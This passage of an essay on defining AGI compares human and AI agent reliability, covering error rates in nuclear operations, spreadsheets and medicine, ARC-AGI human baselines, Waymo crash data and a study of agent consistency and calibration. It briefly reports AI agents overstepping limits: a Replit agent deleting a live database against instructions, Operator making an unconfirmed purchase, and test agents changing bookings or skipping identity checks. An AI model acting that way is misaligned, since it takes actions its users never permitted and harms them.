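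While it lasted, the clause was a counterexample to Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that a declaration of AGI has no implications for business. They could reasonably answer that the threshold mattered only because two companies had tied money to it, and that the same companies later preferred dates, which anyone can check. But other contracts may still tie money to AGI. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that $35 billion of Amazon's planned investment could depend on an AGI milestone or a stock-market listing. GeekWire later found in the filings that a listing could force Amazon to invest the rest. A "Mandatory Funding Event" could also do so, but its definition is redacted, so outsiders can't tell whether it has anything to do with AGI.

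### What the panel would have had to decide

The companies never published the contract's definition. If the panel had worked from the charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", it would have faced a question about reliability in almost every word.

A payroll system might cost a hundredth as much as a clerk and make twice as many mistakes. To judge whether it "outperforms" the clerk, the panel would have had to decide whether a lower cost can make up for errors, and if so, how many.

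"Highly autonomous" is no easier to apply. Suppose a system prepares 1,000 tax returns and gets 50 wrong, and an accountant who reviews them all catches 45 of the errors, so clients receive five faulty returns. If the panel counts only those five, it credits the system with the accountant's work. Counting all 50 would mean judging the system as if it worked without review, and no sensible firm would use it that way.

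The panel would then have needed evidence, and reliability takes many tests to prove. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, an evaluator needs to see it complete about 3,000 independent tasks without a failure, because a system that failed once in 1,000 tasks would have a 5% chance of doing so (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work, GDPval, covers 44 occupations. To apply that standard to each occupation, the panel would have needed about 130,000 results without a failure, each marked by someone competent in the occupation. Showing a success rate above 90% with the same confidence would take only about 29 such results per occupation, or roughly 1,300 in all.

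Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI left GDPval out of the launch material for Astra, and that the benchmark scores one-shot assignments rather than jobs held over months. Even if OpenAI had included it, the results would have covered only isolated tasks.

### Whether people need some line

The obvious reply to Kapoor, Narayanan and Toner is that people often need a threshold, and it can be justified even if nothing changes suddenly at that point. Driving gets worse gradually as a person drinks, but the law still sets a blood alcohol limit. Similarly, a forecasting question has to resolve, a contract has to state when payments stop, and a law has to specify which systems it covers.

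People who use a definition of AGI for different purposes don't necessarily need the same threshold. Aguilera Briones notes that false alarms should be acceptable in a definition meant to trigger safety precautions, but not in one used to settle a public dispute. Each user can instead specify the task, the success rate and the level of supervision. For example, a shop might pay for an agent once it has correctly settled 99% of 5,000 consecutive refund requests, with staff seeing only the cases it refers to them. The shop and its supplier could then agree on whether the agent had passed even if they disagreed about AGI.

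OpenAI has partly moved away from a single AGI threshold. The Decoder reports that Sam Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, aim for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 instead of trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. But they said they would "define what that means" when the time comes, and The Decoder complains that Altman can then pick whatever goal he likes. Replacing "AGI" with a more specific term helps little if the people who gain from success write the test afterwards.

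Specific thresholds also have drawbacks. A law that lists dangerous tasks will omit any that its drafters didn't foresee, so they would have to keep revising the list or add a broader category to cover the rest.

Job loss is a harder case for critics of a single threshold, because the total number of tasks AI can do affects how many people can find other work. Kapoor and Narayanan expect people whose tasks AI takes over to move to tasks it can't yet do. That works only while enough such tasks remain, and separate thresholds for each task wouldn't show when those tasks were running out. Toner lists AI as adaptable as people among her milestones because it could take over the new tasks too. A measure of breadth across the whole economy would therefore be useful. It would have to include reliability, since a person still has to check the work when AI does a task well but not dependably.

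## How reliable people are

Defenders of breadth and advocates of reliability both cite how often people make mistakes. Measured error rates range from about one in a thousand actions to one in two, depending on the work, the conditions and what counts as an error.

### Controls and procedures

Human reliability analysis is a branch of engineering that estimates how often people make mistakes, mainly to work out the risk of accidents at nuclear plants. Its best-known reference work is Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980), which appeared in final form in 1983. An analyst breaks a job into small steps, gives each a nominal error probability (the chance of a mistake under ordinary conditions) and adjusts it for the circumstances. Hanover College's *PSY 330 Human Factors* (2000) reproduces three of the 1980 values:

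| Error | Probability |
|---|---|
| Choosing the wrong control from a group of identical, labelled ones | 0.003 |
| Failing to notice that an item in front of the operator has the wrong status | 0.01 |
| Turning a control the wrong way, under stress, when it works the opposite way from what people expect | 0.5 |

The last value is no better than guessing, and much of the fault lies with whoever designed the control.

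A later method called SPAR-H starts from only two error probabilities, 1 in 100 for diagnosing a situation and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out an action. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Kelly and Boring, 2009), lists the multipliers applied to them. High stress doubles the chance of error and extreme stress multiplies it by five. Having barely enough time multiplies it by ten, and having no written procedure by fifty.

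Multiplying can give impossible results. Suppose an operator has to diagnose a highly complex fault (×5) under extreme stress (×5) with poorly designed displays (×10). The product is 0.01 × 250, or 2.5, and no probability can exceed 1. When three or more conditions are unfavourable, SPAR-H therefore uses another formula, in which N is the nominal value and M the combined multiplier:

p = N × M / (N × (M − 1) + 1)

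It gives 0.72 for this operator. These figures imply that a trained professional would get the diagnosis wrong more often than not, but nobody would conclude that the operator lacks general intelligence.

Many of the numbers in this field are experts' estimates. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces where that method's multipliers come from. A more recent compilation by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still combines expert judgment with experiments and records from real operations.

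Direct counts are scarcer. In one study for the NRC, licensed operators failed 45 of 4,071 critical tasks during simulator examinations, or 1.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8% to 1.5%. That is a success rate of 98.9%, just short of two nines in Karpathy's terms. The study includes no claims about how the same operators would perform in a real accident, where they would be under more stress but would not have an examiner watching them.

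### Spreadsheets

Office work is closer to what people expect of AGI, and spreadsheets are convenient to study because an auditor can check every formula. Raymond Panko, who has collected research on spreadsheet errors for decades, reports in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) that an average of 3.9% of cells contain errors when the person considers the spreadsheet finished. He says research on other kinds of human error would predict between 1% and 5%. Error rates in software are similar. According to *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008), more than 20 field studies found that a few percent of lines of code were wrong even after careful development.

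Even a small error rate per cell is enough to put errors in most spreadsheets. If a final figure depends on 100 cells and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 63%. If each cell has a 3.9% chance of being wrong, it is 98%. Audits of real spreadsheets fit this fairly well. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) cites a review by Panko in which 94% of 88 spreadsheets contained an error.

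The same paper describes a later audit in which the error rate depends heavily on how errors are counted. Powell and colleagues examined 50 working spreadsheets from a bank, a college, two consulting companies and elsewhere, and found errors in 1.79% of 270,722 formulas. But each mistake affected about ten cells on average, presumably because people copy formulas, so there was only about one separate mistake per 560 formulas. Someone arguing that a model is as reliable as an office worker could choose whichever rate suited the argument.

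### Diagnoses and repeated judgments

In medicine, Singh, Meyer and Thomas combined three large studies of American outpatient records in 2014. Reviewers looked for cases in which the doctor had enough information to make or pursue the right diagnosis but didn't. The researchers estimated that this happens to about 5% of adult outpatients a year, some 12 million people. In 2003, Shojania and colleagues reviewed 53 sets of autopsies and found that a median of 23.5% revealed a major diagnosis the doctors had missed. Hospitals tend to request autopsies when a death is puzzling, so this figure overstates the error rate for ordinary patients. The outpatient figure could be too low, because reviewers can only find what the records contain.

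None of these figures shows whether a person would make the same mistake again, which is what pass^k measures in a machine. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, uses the term "occasion noise" for the variation in one person's judgments of the same case at different times. In one of the book's examples, 22 physicians examined the same 13 angiograms (X-ray images of blood vessels) twice, several months apart, and disagreed with themselves between 63% and 92% of the time. In another, software developers were asked on two separate days to estimate how long the same task would take, and their estimates differed by 71% on average.

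These striking numbers were chosen to make a case, and neither example is a clean measure of error. Two estimates can differ without either being far off, and people will disagree with themselves more often when the scale is finer.

Fingerprint comparison is a better test because researchers can know in advance whether two prints came from the same finger. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners after about seven months on pairs of prints they had already judged. The examiners repeated 89% of their decisions that two prints matched and 90% of their decisions that they didn't. Most of the decisions they changed became "inconclusive". They repeated none of their four false matches and only 30% of the decisions that had wrongly ruled out a match.

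Most of the examiners' errors were therefore like agent A's, in that they would probably have got the same pair right on another day, or at least declined to answer. So people who are good at their work can be inconsistent as well as fallible, and a criterion that required the same result every time would exclude them. It is unclear how closely this finding applies to other professions, because few of them have tested the same people twice on cases with known answers.

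### The average person and the panel

Claims about human performance on the ARC-AGI benchmarks depend heavily on which humans one means. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested 407 members of the public and kept only tasks that at least two people had solved. In that sense, people can do 100% of the benchmark.

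The average person can't. Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* puts the average human score at 60%. Chollet and colleagues report three figures of their own:

- 62% of all attempts succeeded, including attempts at candidate puzzles that they later dropped;
- 66% succeeded across all the attempts in their evaluation of the final benchmark;
- 75% succeeded when they averaged the results task by task.

A model that scored 65% would be better than the average tester by two of these four numbers and worse by the other two. The differences come from how the numbers were calculated and which tasks were chosen, not from the model. The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* discusses AI scores above the human average.

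In machine terms, 60% is an average success rate and 100% is closer to pass@10, with ten different people making the ten attempts. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* says about nine or ten people tried each task. If only one person in ten can solve a puzzle, there is still a 26% chance that at least two of ten testers will, which is enough for the puzzle to count as solvable by humans. *H-ARC* (2024) found a similar gap on the first ARC benchmark. On average, people solved 47.8% of the evaluation tasks on the first attempt and 64.2% within three, but 98.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one person.

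ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that have no instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says that about ten people tried each game, and that ARC Prize again required at least two of them to finish it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that players of the 25 public games succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished one game, but only two of fourteen finished another, and only six of the 25 games had a success rate above 50%. The private games, on which ARC Prize scores AI models, are harder, so the average person would probably finish fewer than 42% of them.

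| Benchmark | What the panel solved | What individuals solved |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, evaluation set | 98.8% by at least one person | 47.8% on the first attempt, 64.2% within three |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 100% by at least two people | 60% to 75%, depending on the method |
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | 100% by at least two people | 42% |

A low score in these tests doesn't always mean someone lacked the ability. ARC-AGI-3 players had at least 20 minutes for each game, but half of the unsuccessful attempts ended within 5.9 minutes. Players earned $5 for each game they finished, and some skipped the harder games to look for easier ones. ARC Prize excluded the most obvious cases, but other players may have given up on games they could have finished. Defenders of breadth argue that a machine's low score doesn't always show a lack of ability either.

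The ARC-AGI-3 score also requires a human baseline for the number of moves needed to complete a level. For each level, ARC Prize divides this baseline by the number of moves the model took and squares the result. The baseline was originally the second-best human, but ARC Prize changed it to the median player after finding that one lucky run could set the standard. If the second-best player needs 20 moves and the median player needs 30, a model that takes 30 moves scores 44% against the second-best player and 100% against the median. ARC Prize says the change, together with a higher cap on the score for each level, raised scores by only half a percentage point. But the leading models scored below 1% at the time, and changing the baseline has a much larger effect on the score of a model that plays about as efficiently as people.

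ARC Prize's "median player" is the median among people who completed the level, so those who got stuck don't affect the baseline. A score of 100% represents a hypothetical player who never gets stuck and always plays about as efficiently as a typical finisher. Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness falls well short of that. It may be a good result compared with the people who came to the testing centre, most of whom failed most of the games, but nobody can say exactly how good because ARC Prize hasn't published the average person's score on the private games. AGI Society also reports that Astra used fewer moves than the median baseline on 96% of levels, presumably in the run on the other harness, where it scored 99.9%.

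Each person could play a game only once, so the data can't show whether someone who finished a game would reliably finish similar ones.

### Paid experts who fail

METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks, pays skilled people to attempt the same tasks as the models. For its RE-Bench tests in 2024, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at open-ended machine-learning research problems. They failed to improve on the starting solution in 18% of attempts, and matched or beat METR's own reference solution in only 24%.

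These people were capable in their own field, and their results make it harder to say what human-level reliability would be for such work. METR's time horizons (the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate) are based on how long a task took the people who succeeded at it, so they don't show how often people fail. Suppose a model completes half of the tasks that take people four hours. If paid experts complete 60% of those tasks, the model is nearly as reliable as they are, but if they complete 95%, it is much less reliable.

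Paid testers may not be the right comparison, however. They work on unfamiliar problems without colleagues, and they don't risk being fired if they give up. An employee who has worked on a project for a year would probably fail less often. METR's experts show what skilled people who are new to a project can do in a day. That is a suitable baseline for a model that is also new to the project, but an employer considering replacing the employee needs a different one.

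### Crashes per mile

Driving is one of the few activities for which researchers have counted human and machine failures on the same scale. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two studies by Kusano and colleagues that compared Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers. Over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's rate was 80% lower for crashes with a reported injury and 55% lower for crashes reported to the police.

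The second study, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer crashes with a reported injury (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). For crashes of all types with a suspected serious injury or a death, the reduction was 85%, but the interval is wider, from 39% to 99%, because such crashes are rare.

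Kusano works for Waymo, so evidence from other kinds of records is useful. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving new cars with modern safety features, it had 86% and 90% fewer. The stricter human baseline hardly changes the result, unlike on ARC-AGI.

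The results don't carry over to driverless cars in general. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless services in San Francisco. Waymo's crash rate was below the human benchmark, but Cruise's was well above it. Both rates are based on about a million miles or less.

Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles. At that rate, we would expect less than one death in the 56.7 million miles of the larger study, and only two or three in the 200 million miles that Waymo passed in February 2026.

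Waymo's system only drives, and only in certain areas, so it is not a candidate for AGI under any definition that requires breadth. But it shows that a machine can be more dependable than people at a task where the situation keeps changing and no list of rules covers everything. The comparison was possible because a mile and an injury mean about the same whoever is driving. Nobody has an equally good unit for measuring legal advice or project management.

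### What happens after a mistake

An error rate doesn't measure what people do about their errors. Participants in debates about AI often cite four differences between how people and AI systems handle errors, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Kelly and Boring tell their students that people spontaneously correct many potentially serious errors, but they give no numbers. Panko's *Thinking is Bad* (2008) suggests that detection rates differ between types of spreadsheet error. The 3.9% of cells that are wrong in finished spreadsheets are those their makers did not catch, so it is fair to compare that figure with the error rate of a model that has also had time to check its work.

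People are also thought to know when to stop and ask for help. The fingerprint examiners' switch to "inconclusive" supports this, as does the study in which people lost confidence in their ratings of news sources when the evidence was thin. In both cases, "I don't know" was an acceptable answer. People may well guess instead in jobs where asking for help looks incompetent, and further studies would be needed to find out how often. A Waymo car can also ask a human employee for help in a confusing situation, so this ability isn't unique to people.

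The evidence that practice makes people more reliable is weaker than one might expect, at least for spreadsheets. SPAR-H assumes that an inexperienced operator is 20 times as likely to get a diagnosis wrong as a highly experienced one. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) describes an experiment in which business students with at least 250 hours of experience in building spreadsheets made errors in 1.1% of cells, compared with 2.1% for students with little or none. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 17 experienced students, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Errors in a spreadsheet are rarely obvious to the person who made them, so practice may help more in jobs where people discover their mistakes quickly.

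The evidence is best for second checks, and it shows that they work less well than simple arithmetic suggests. If two people each miss a problem 1% of the time, and their failures are independent, both will miss it once in 10,000 cases. But people who work together tend to make the same mistakes. SPAR-H raises the second person's chance of error according to how much the two have in common:

| Dependence between the two people | Chance the second fails if the first has | Chance that both fail |
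|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | 6% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | 15% | 1 in 660 |
| High | 50.5% | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 100% | 1 in 100 |

If two people belong to the same crew and act at about the same time in the same place, SPAR-H treats their dependence as complete, which means it assumes the second person adds no protection. These values are rules of thumb, but experiments also show limited gains from adding people. In 1997 Panko and Halverson had undergraduates build a spreadsheet alone, in pairs or in groups of four. The cell error rate was 5.6% for individuals, 3.8% for pairs and 1.9% for groups of four. The share of spreadsheets with at least one error fell much less, from 79% to 78% and 64%. Groups of three did better in a later experiment, with errors in 27% of their spreadsheets, compared with 86% for people working alone.

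Kelly and Boring's course materials describe two radiation therapy cases that show checks working and failing. In one, from November 1991, a physicist picked up the wrong patient's chart and entered its treatment settings into the machine. He and a doctor then checked the printout against the chart, and the two matched because both were for the wrong patient. A bystander then asked how long the treatment would take. The doctor said about a minute and a half and the physicist said more than 400 seconds, so the doctor looked at the chart again and found the mistake. The patient's lips had received some unintended radiation, but he had no reported ill effects.

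A year later, during another treatment, three technologists and a physician saw a radiation alarm flashing. They all assumed it was faulty and reset it, and nobody used the portable meter that would have shown whether the alarm was correct. A radioactive source stayed in the patient's body for almost four days. She died the day after the source came out, and the Commission's medical consultant judged that the radiation had probably contributed to her death.

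An employer comparing AI with people has to compare whole arrangements, including who does the work, who checks it and how much their mistakes overlap. A hospital that replaced one of two clinicians with a model might gain a checker that makes different mistakes from the remaining clinician, even if the model errs more often than the person it replaced. If the hospital replaced both clinicians with copies of the same model, the copies might share most of their mistakes, so the second would catch few of the first's.

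## How far dependability lags behind ability in current systems

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 and concluded that the models had become much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. That conclusion is based on an average of several measures, some of which have improved far more than others. An earlier draft covering 14 models had the same conclusion, according to *New Paper*, a post in AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter that two of the researchers write. To explain why they measured reliability separately from success rates, the researchers cite a survey by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Unreliability was the most common concern about AI among the more than 80,000 people surveyed.

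### How the study works

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failing for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and his co-authors argue that nobody can yet apply this definition to AI agents. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. The software and data around it keep changing. Users can also ask it for almost anything, so there is no fixed mix of requests over which to calculate a failure rate.

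The last of these problems comes from breadth. Unlike the requirements for a car's brakes, the tasks people will ask of a general system can't all be listed, so any single reliability figure depends on which tasks the evaluator picked.

Rabanser and colleagues picked two sets. One is GAIA, 165 questions that call for web searches, work with files and several steps of reasoning, and that each have one correct answer. People typically get more than 90% of them right. The other consists of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service tests. For each model, the researchers:

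- ran every task five times with the same instructions;
- tried five rewordings of every task, which GPT-4o wrote in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations;
- simulated faults, such as timeouts, in 20% of the agent's calls to its tools;
- changed the format of dates and the names of data fields;
- asked the model after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100;
- had GPT-4o read the record of each run and look for broken rules.

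Every measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The overall reliability score is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. The researchers report safety separately, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

The detailed figures below for the airline tasks come from the project's website, in Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

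| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Compliance with rules | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

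Claude 3 Haiku was a small, cheap model even in 2024, so comparing it with GPT-5.5 exaggerates the progress made in two years. The paper also describes five runs of each of the 26 tasks, but its figures fit three runs of each, or 78 per model. A score of 79.5%, for example, matches 62 successes in 78 runs but no whole number of successes in 130. The study doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than all three models.

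### Repeated attempts

Outcome consistency averages (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. The formula starts from the variance of the outcome, p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

A task that an agent passes in three of five runs has p = 0.6 and scores (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04. Four passes out of five score 0.36, and five passes or none score 1. The ICML 2026 version of the paper corrects a mistake in how an earlier preprint stated this calculation.

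Testing with few runs inflates an erratic agent's score. If the agent's true chance of success were 50% on every task, it would deserve a score of 0, but it would average 0.2 over five runs and 0.33 over three, because some tasks would come out mostly passes or mostly failures by chance.

The scores imply that Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on seven of the 26 airline tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and GPT-5.5 on five. This is slow progress, given that the success rate almost quadrupled.

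Accuracy and consistency are even less closely related on GAIA. In the results table of Princeton University's *Benchmark*, the most accurate model answers 79.2% of the questions correctly and the least accurate 12.9%, yet both have an outcome consistency of 0.84, because the first usually gets a question right on every attempt and the second usually gets it wrong on every attempt. GPT-5.5, with 62.8% accuracy, has a consistency of only 0.60.

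A model can also be dependable in one kind of work and erratic in another. Princeton University's *Agent* puts GPT-5.5's overall reliability at 0.89 on the airline tasks, second of the 15 models, and at 0.79 on GAIA, where it ranks eighth. The researchers suggest that the airline tasks allow only a few valid sequences of actions, while an open web search can go wrong in many ways.

Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, list randomness in generating text, vague instructions, search tools that return different results and changes to the model itself as possible causes of inconsistency. Rabanser and colleagues turned off the deliberate randomness where the models allowed this and still found variation, which they attribute to rounding in the arithmetic and to server load. Small models are often at least as consistent as large ones. The researchers' explanation is that a large model can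 solve a problem in more ways, so its attempts differ more.

Outcome consistency makes up a third of the consistency score. Another third measures whether the agent takes the same steps each time. Agents tend to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scores 0.71 for the mix of actions and 0.53 for their sequence. The remaining third measures whether the agent uses similar amounts of time and computing each time it answers the same question. GPT-5.5 scores 0.61, which means that its use typically varies by about half the average.

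Stable steps and costs matter to an auditor or an accountant, but someone who only wants a correct answer may not care about them. Variety is an advantage in brainstorming, and the researchers invite users to drop any measure that doesn't suit their purpose. Consistency makes up a third of the overall reliability score, and only a third of that, or a ninth of the total, depends on whether repeated attempts give the same result. Outcome consistency is therefore a better measure than the overall score of whether AI agents give different answers from one day to the next.

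### Rewording and faults

On GAIA, scores for robustness to rewording range from 0.66 to 1.00. A score of 0.66 means that a model keeps about two-thirds of its success rate when the task is reworded. The model with the highest overall reliability scores only 0.77, so its success rate falls from 68.5% to about 53% when the user types carelessly. GPT-5.5 scores 0.91. On the airline tasks, most recent models lose very little.

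Rabanser and colleagues think an agent that misreads an airline request can still take only a few actions, whereas on GAIA it may start an entirely different search and build on the mistake. If so, agents that look robust in a controlled test could be fragile in open-ended work, which a broad system would have to do.

The rewordings may account for some of the drop. In one published example, the original question was about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. GPT-4o reworded it to name Paris, which left the agent less to work out. Other rewordings could have dropped a detail the agent needed, and the only content filter the paper describes removed very short ones. Checking a sample by hand would show how much of the drop is real.

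Scores for coping with faults are close to 1 for almost every model, but the test is mild. According to the pseudocode in the paper, the software around the agent retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, so the agent encounters a fault in only about 2% of its calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). In a task with 20 calls, it has about a one in three chance of encountering any fault. The researchers acknowledge that their disruptions cover only part of what agents encounter in practice, where companies redesign databases and replace the software that agents rely on.

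The study also changes one condition at a time. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) proposes testing repeated runs, altered tasks and tool failures together, an approach taken from engineers who deliberately break parts of their own systems. Suppose an agent keeps 90% of its successes when a user rewords the task, and 90% when a tool fails. If the effects are independent, it keeps 81% when both happen, but it could keep far fewer if the rewording makes it worse at noticing the failure.

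### Knowing when it is wrong

Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and when it refused to pay, a Canadian tribunal held it responsible for the chatbot's answer. The error would have cost much less if the chatbot had flagged its answer as uncertain and referred the customer to a person.

Calibration measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its overall success rate. A score of 0.33 means an average gap of 67 percentage points, and 0.89 means a gap of 11. Rabanser and colleagues say calibration is one of the clearest improvements, and suggest that developers have learned to train overconfidence out of their models.

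The airline results for the three models in the table have a simpler explanation. The researchers report that agents were overconfident on these tasks. If that held at every level of confidence, adding the gap to the success rate gives a model's average confidence:

- Claude 3 Haiku: 20.5% + 67.1 points = about 88%;
- GPT-5.2: 60.3% + 27.2 points = about 88%;
- GPT-5.5: 79.5% + 11.0 points = about 91%.

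By this calculation, the models' stated confidence stayed at about 90% while their accuracy rose. GAIA provides better evidence of real progress, because one model there had a success rate of 68.5% and a gap of only three points between its stated confidence and that rate. The gap would have been much larger if the model had always reported near-certainty.

The same problem affects the predictability score, which makes up a third of overall reliability. The score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. If a model always reported 100% confidence, its score would equal its success rate. So overall reliability is not fully independent of accuracy, although the researchers designed it to be. Predictability accounts for more than four-fifths of GPT-5.5's 0.185 lead over Claude 3 Haiku in overall reliability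 on the airline tasks.

Discrimination is more useful to someone deciding which answers to check. It is the chance that a model was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the airline tasks, it rises from 0.41 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.72 for GPT-5.5. On GAIA it has hardly improved, and some of the newest models do worse than earlier ones. The most accurate model on GAIA fails about one question in five, but its discrimination is only 0.57, so its confidence is little help in finding the answers it got wrong.

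On the airline tasks, only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 could raise their success rates by declining the tasks on which their confidence was lowest, and the gains were modest. The evidence that AI agents are learning when to ask for help is therefore weak.

People who can't predict an agent may also use it less. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a study by Shome and colleagues in which people hesitated to give an agent instructions because they didn't know how far it would go in carrying them out.

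### Broken rules

Compliance with rules improved the most. On the airline tasks, Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 50 of its 78 runs, GPT-5.2 in 4 and GPT-5.5 in 5. The rules forbid changing a booking without permission, charging or refunding the wrong amount, skipping identity checks and letting a customer talk the agent out of a policy. Wrong amounts were the most common violation.

The violations that remain are only slightly milder. The study weights each run by its worst violation, with 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The average weight was 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku, 0.63 for GPT-5.2 and 0.60 for GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 averages come from only four and five runs respectively, so a single run could change them noticeably. Across all the models, Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but warn that a rare severe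 one can be expensive.

The researchers used GPT-4o to judge which actions were violations. This 2024 model is weaker than most of the models it was judging, so it may have missed subtle violations or flagged legitimate actions. The researchers acknowledge that AI judges can be unreliable. People could check GPT-4o's accuracy by marking a sample of the same records.

The paper also claims that its measures could have exposed several well-known failures in advance. In one, an agent made by Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. In another, OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation. The claim is plausible, but it was made in hindsight, and the researchers did not run their tests on either system.

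### Whether a capable model is automatically reliable

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from capability, because two models with the same success rate can still fail in different ways, like agents A and B. They accept that a perfect model would also be reliable, since a model that is always right gives the same result every time and is perfectly calibrated if it claims to be certain, but they say current models are far from perfect.

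The objection holds only if a model is nearly perfect, as the lower bound on outcome consistency shows. For a given average success rate a, outcome consistency is lowest, at (2a − 1)², when the model has the same chance of success on every task.

| Average success rate | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.96 |
| 99.9% | 0.996 |

At 80% accuracy, roughly where the best models in the study are, consistency across repeated attempts could be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so it is well worth measuring. At 99% accuracy, it has little room to vary. The objection is therefore right about repeated attempts by very accurate models. But it is wrong about rewording, even at 100% accuracy, because a perfect score on one set of wordings doesn't guarantee success on any other.

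The GAIA results give the objection some support. Across the 15 models, accuracy correlates strongly (about 0.76) with overall reliability on the researchers' scale, though this is partly because the predictability score rewards accuracy. Accuracy correlates only weakly (about 0.3) with outcome consistency, which measures whether a model repeats its result.

The researchers add that models will stay far from perfect for the foreseeable future, because people keep designing harder benchmarks. This applies less to jobs than to benchmarks. An airline's refund policy doesn't become harder when models improve, and the success rate on the airline tasks rose by 19 percentage points in the four months between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. On a fixed job, growing capability could bring a system close enough to perfect that reliability follows more or less automatically. If AGI means matching people across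 a fixed range of tasks, the same could eventually happen for AGI. But that range is very wide, and a system would have to be close to perfect on almost all of it before anyone could infer its reliability from its average score.

### Harnesses and faulty answer keys

The study uses one harness for each benchmark, but switching harnesses can change results more than switching to a new model. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* reports that the model scores 33% on the hard version with the general-purpose harness that the reliability study used for GAIA, and 42% with a harness built for the benchmark. Princeton University's *Claude Code* reports that the same model scores 78% with Anthropic's own harness, at a lower cost. Princeton University's *HAL* reports that the team then corrected some grading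 errors by hand and declared the benchmark solved.

These success rates don't show that a better harness makes an agent more consistent, but one that lets an agent check its work plausibly could. The low consistency on GAIA therefore describes the models in one particular harness, and companies that use AI agents seriously would probably choose a better one. Rabanser and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

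Faulty benchmarks also distort measurements of reliability. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, and Princeton University lists 24 of them as having problems such as wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. An agent that always did the right thing would have scored only 52% if all 24 had counted against it. The study therefore uses only the other 26.

Cleaning the benchmark improved almost every agent's scores for predictability and safety. A model that solves a task and says it is confident looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency scores didn't reliably improve. This may be because the formula gives a perfect 1 for consistency on a task that an agent fails every time because of a wrong answer key, so removing the task can lower the agent's score.

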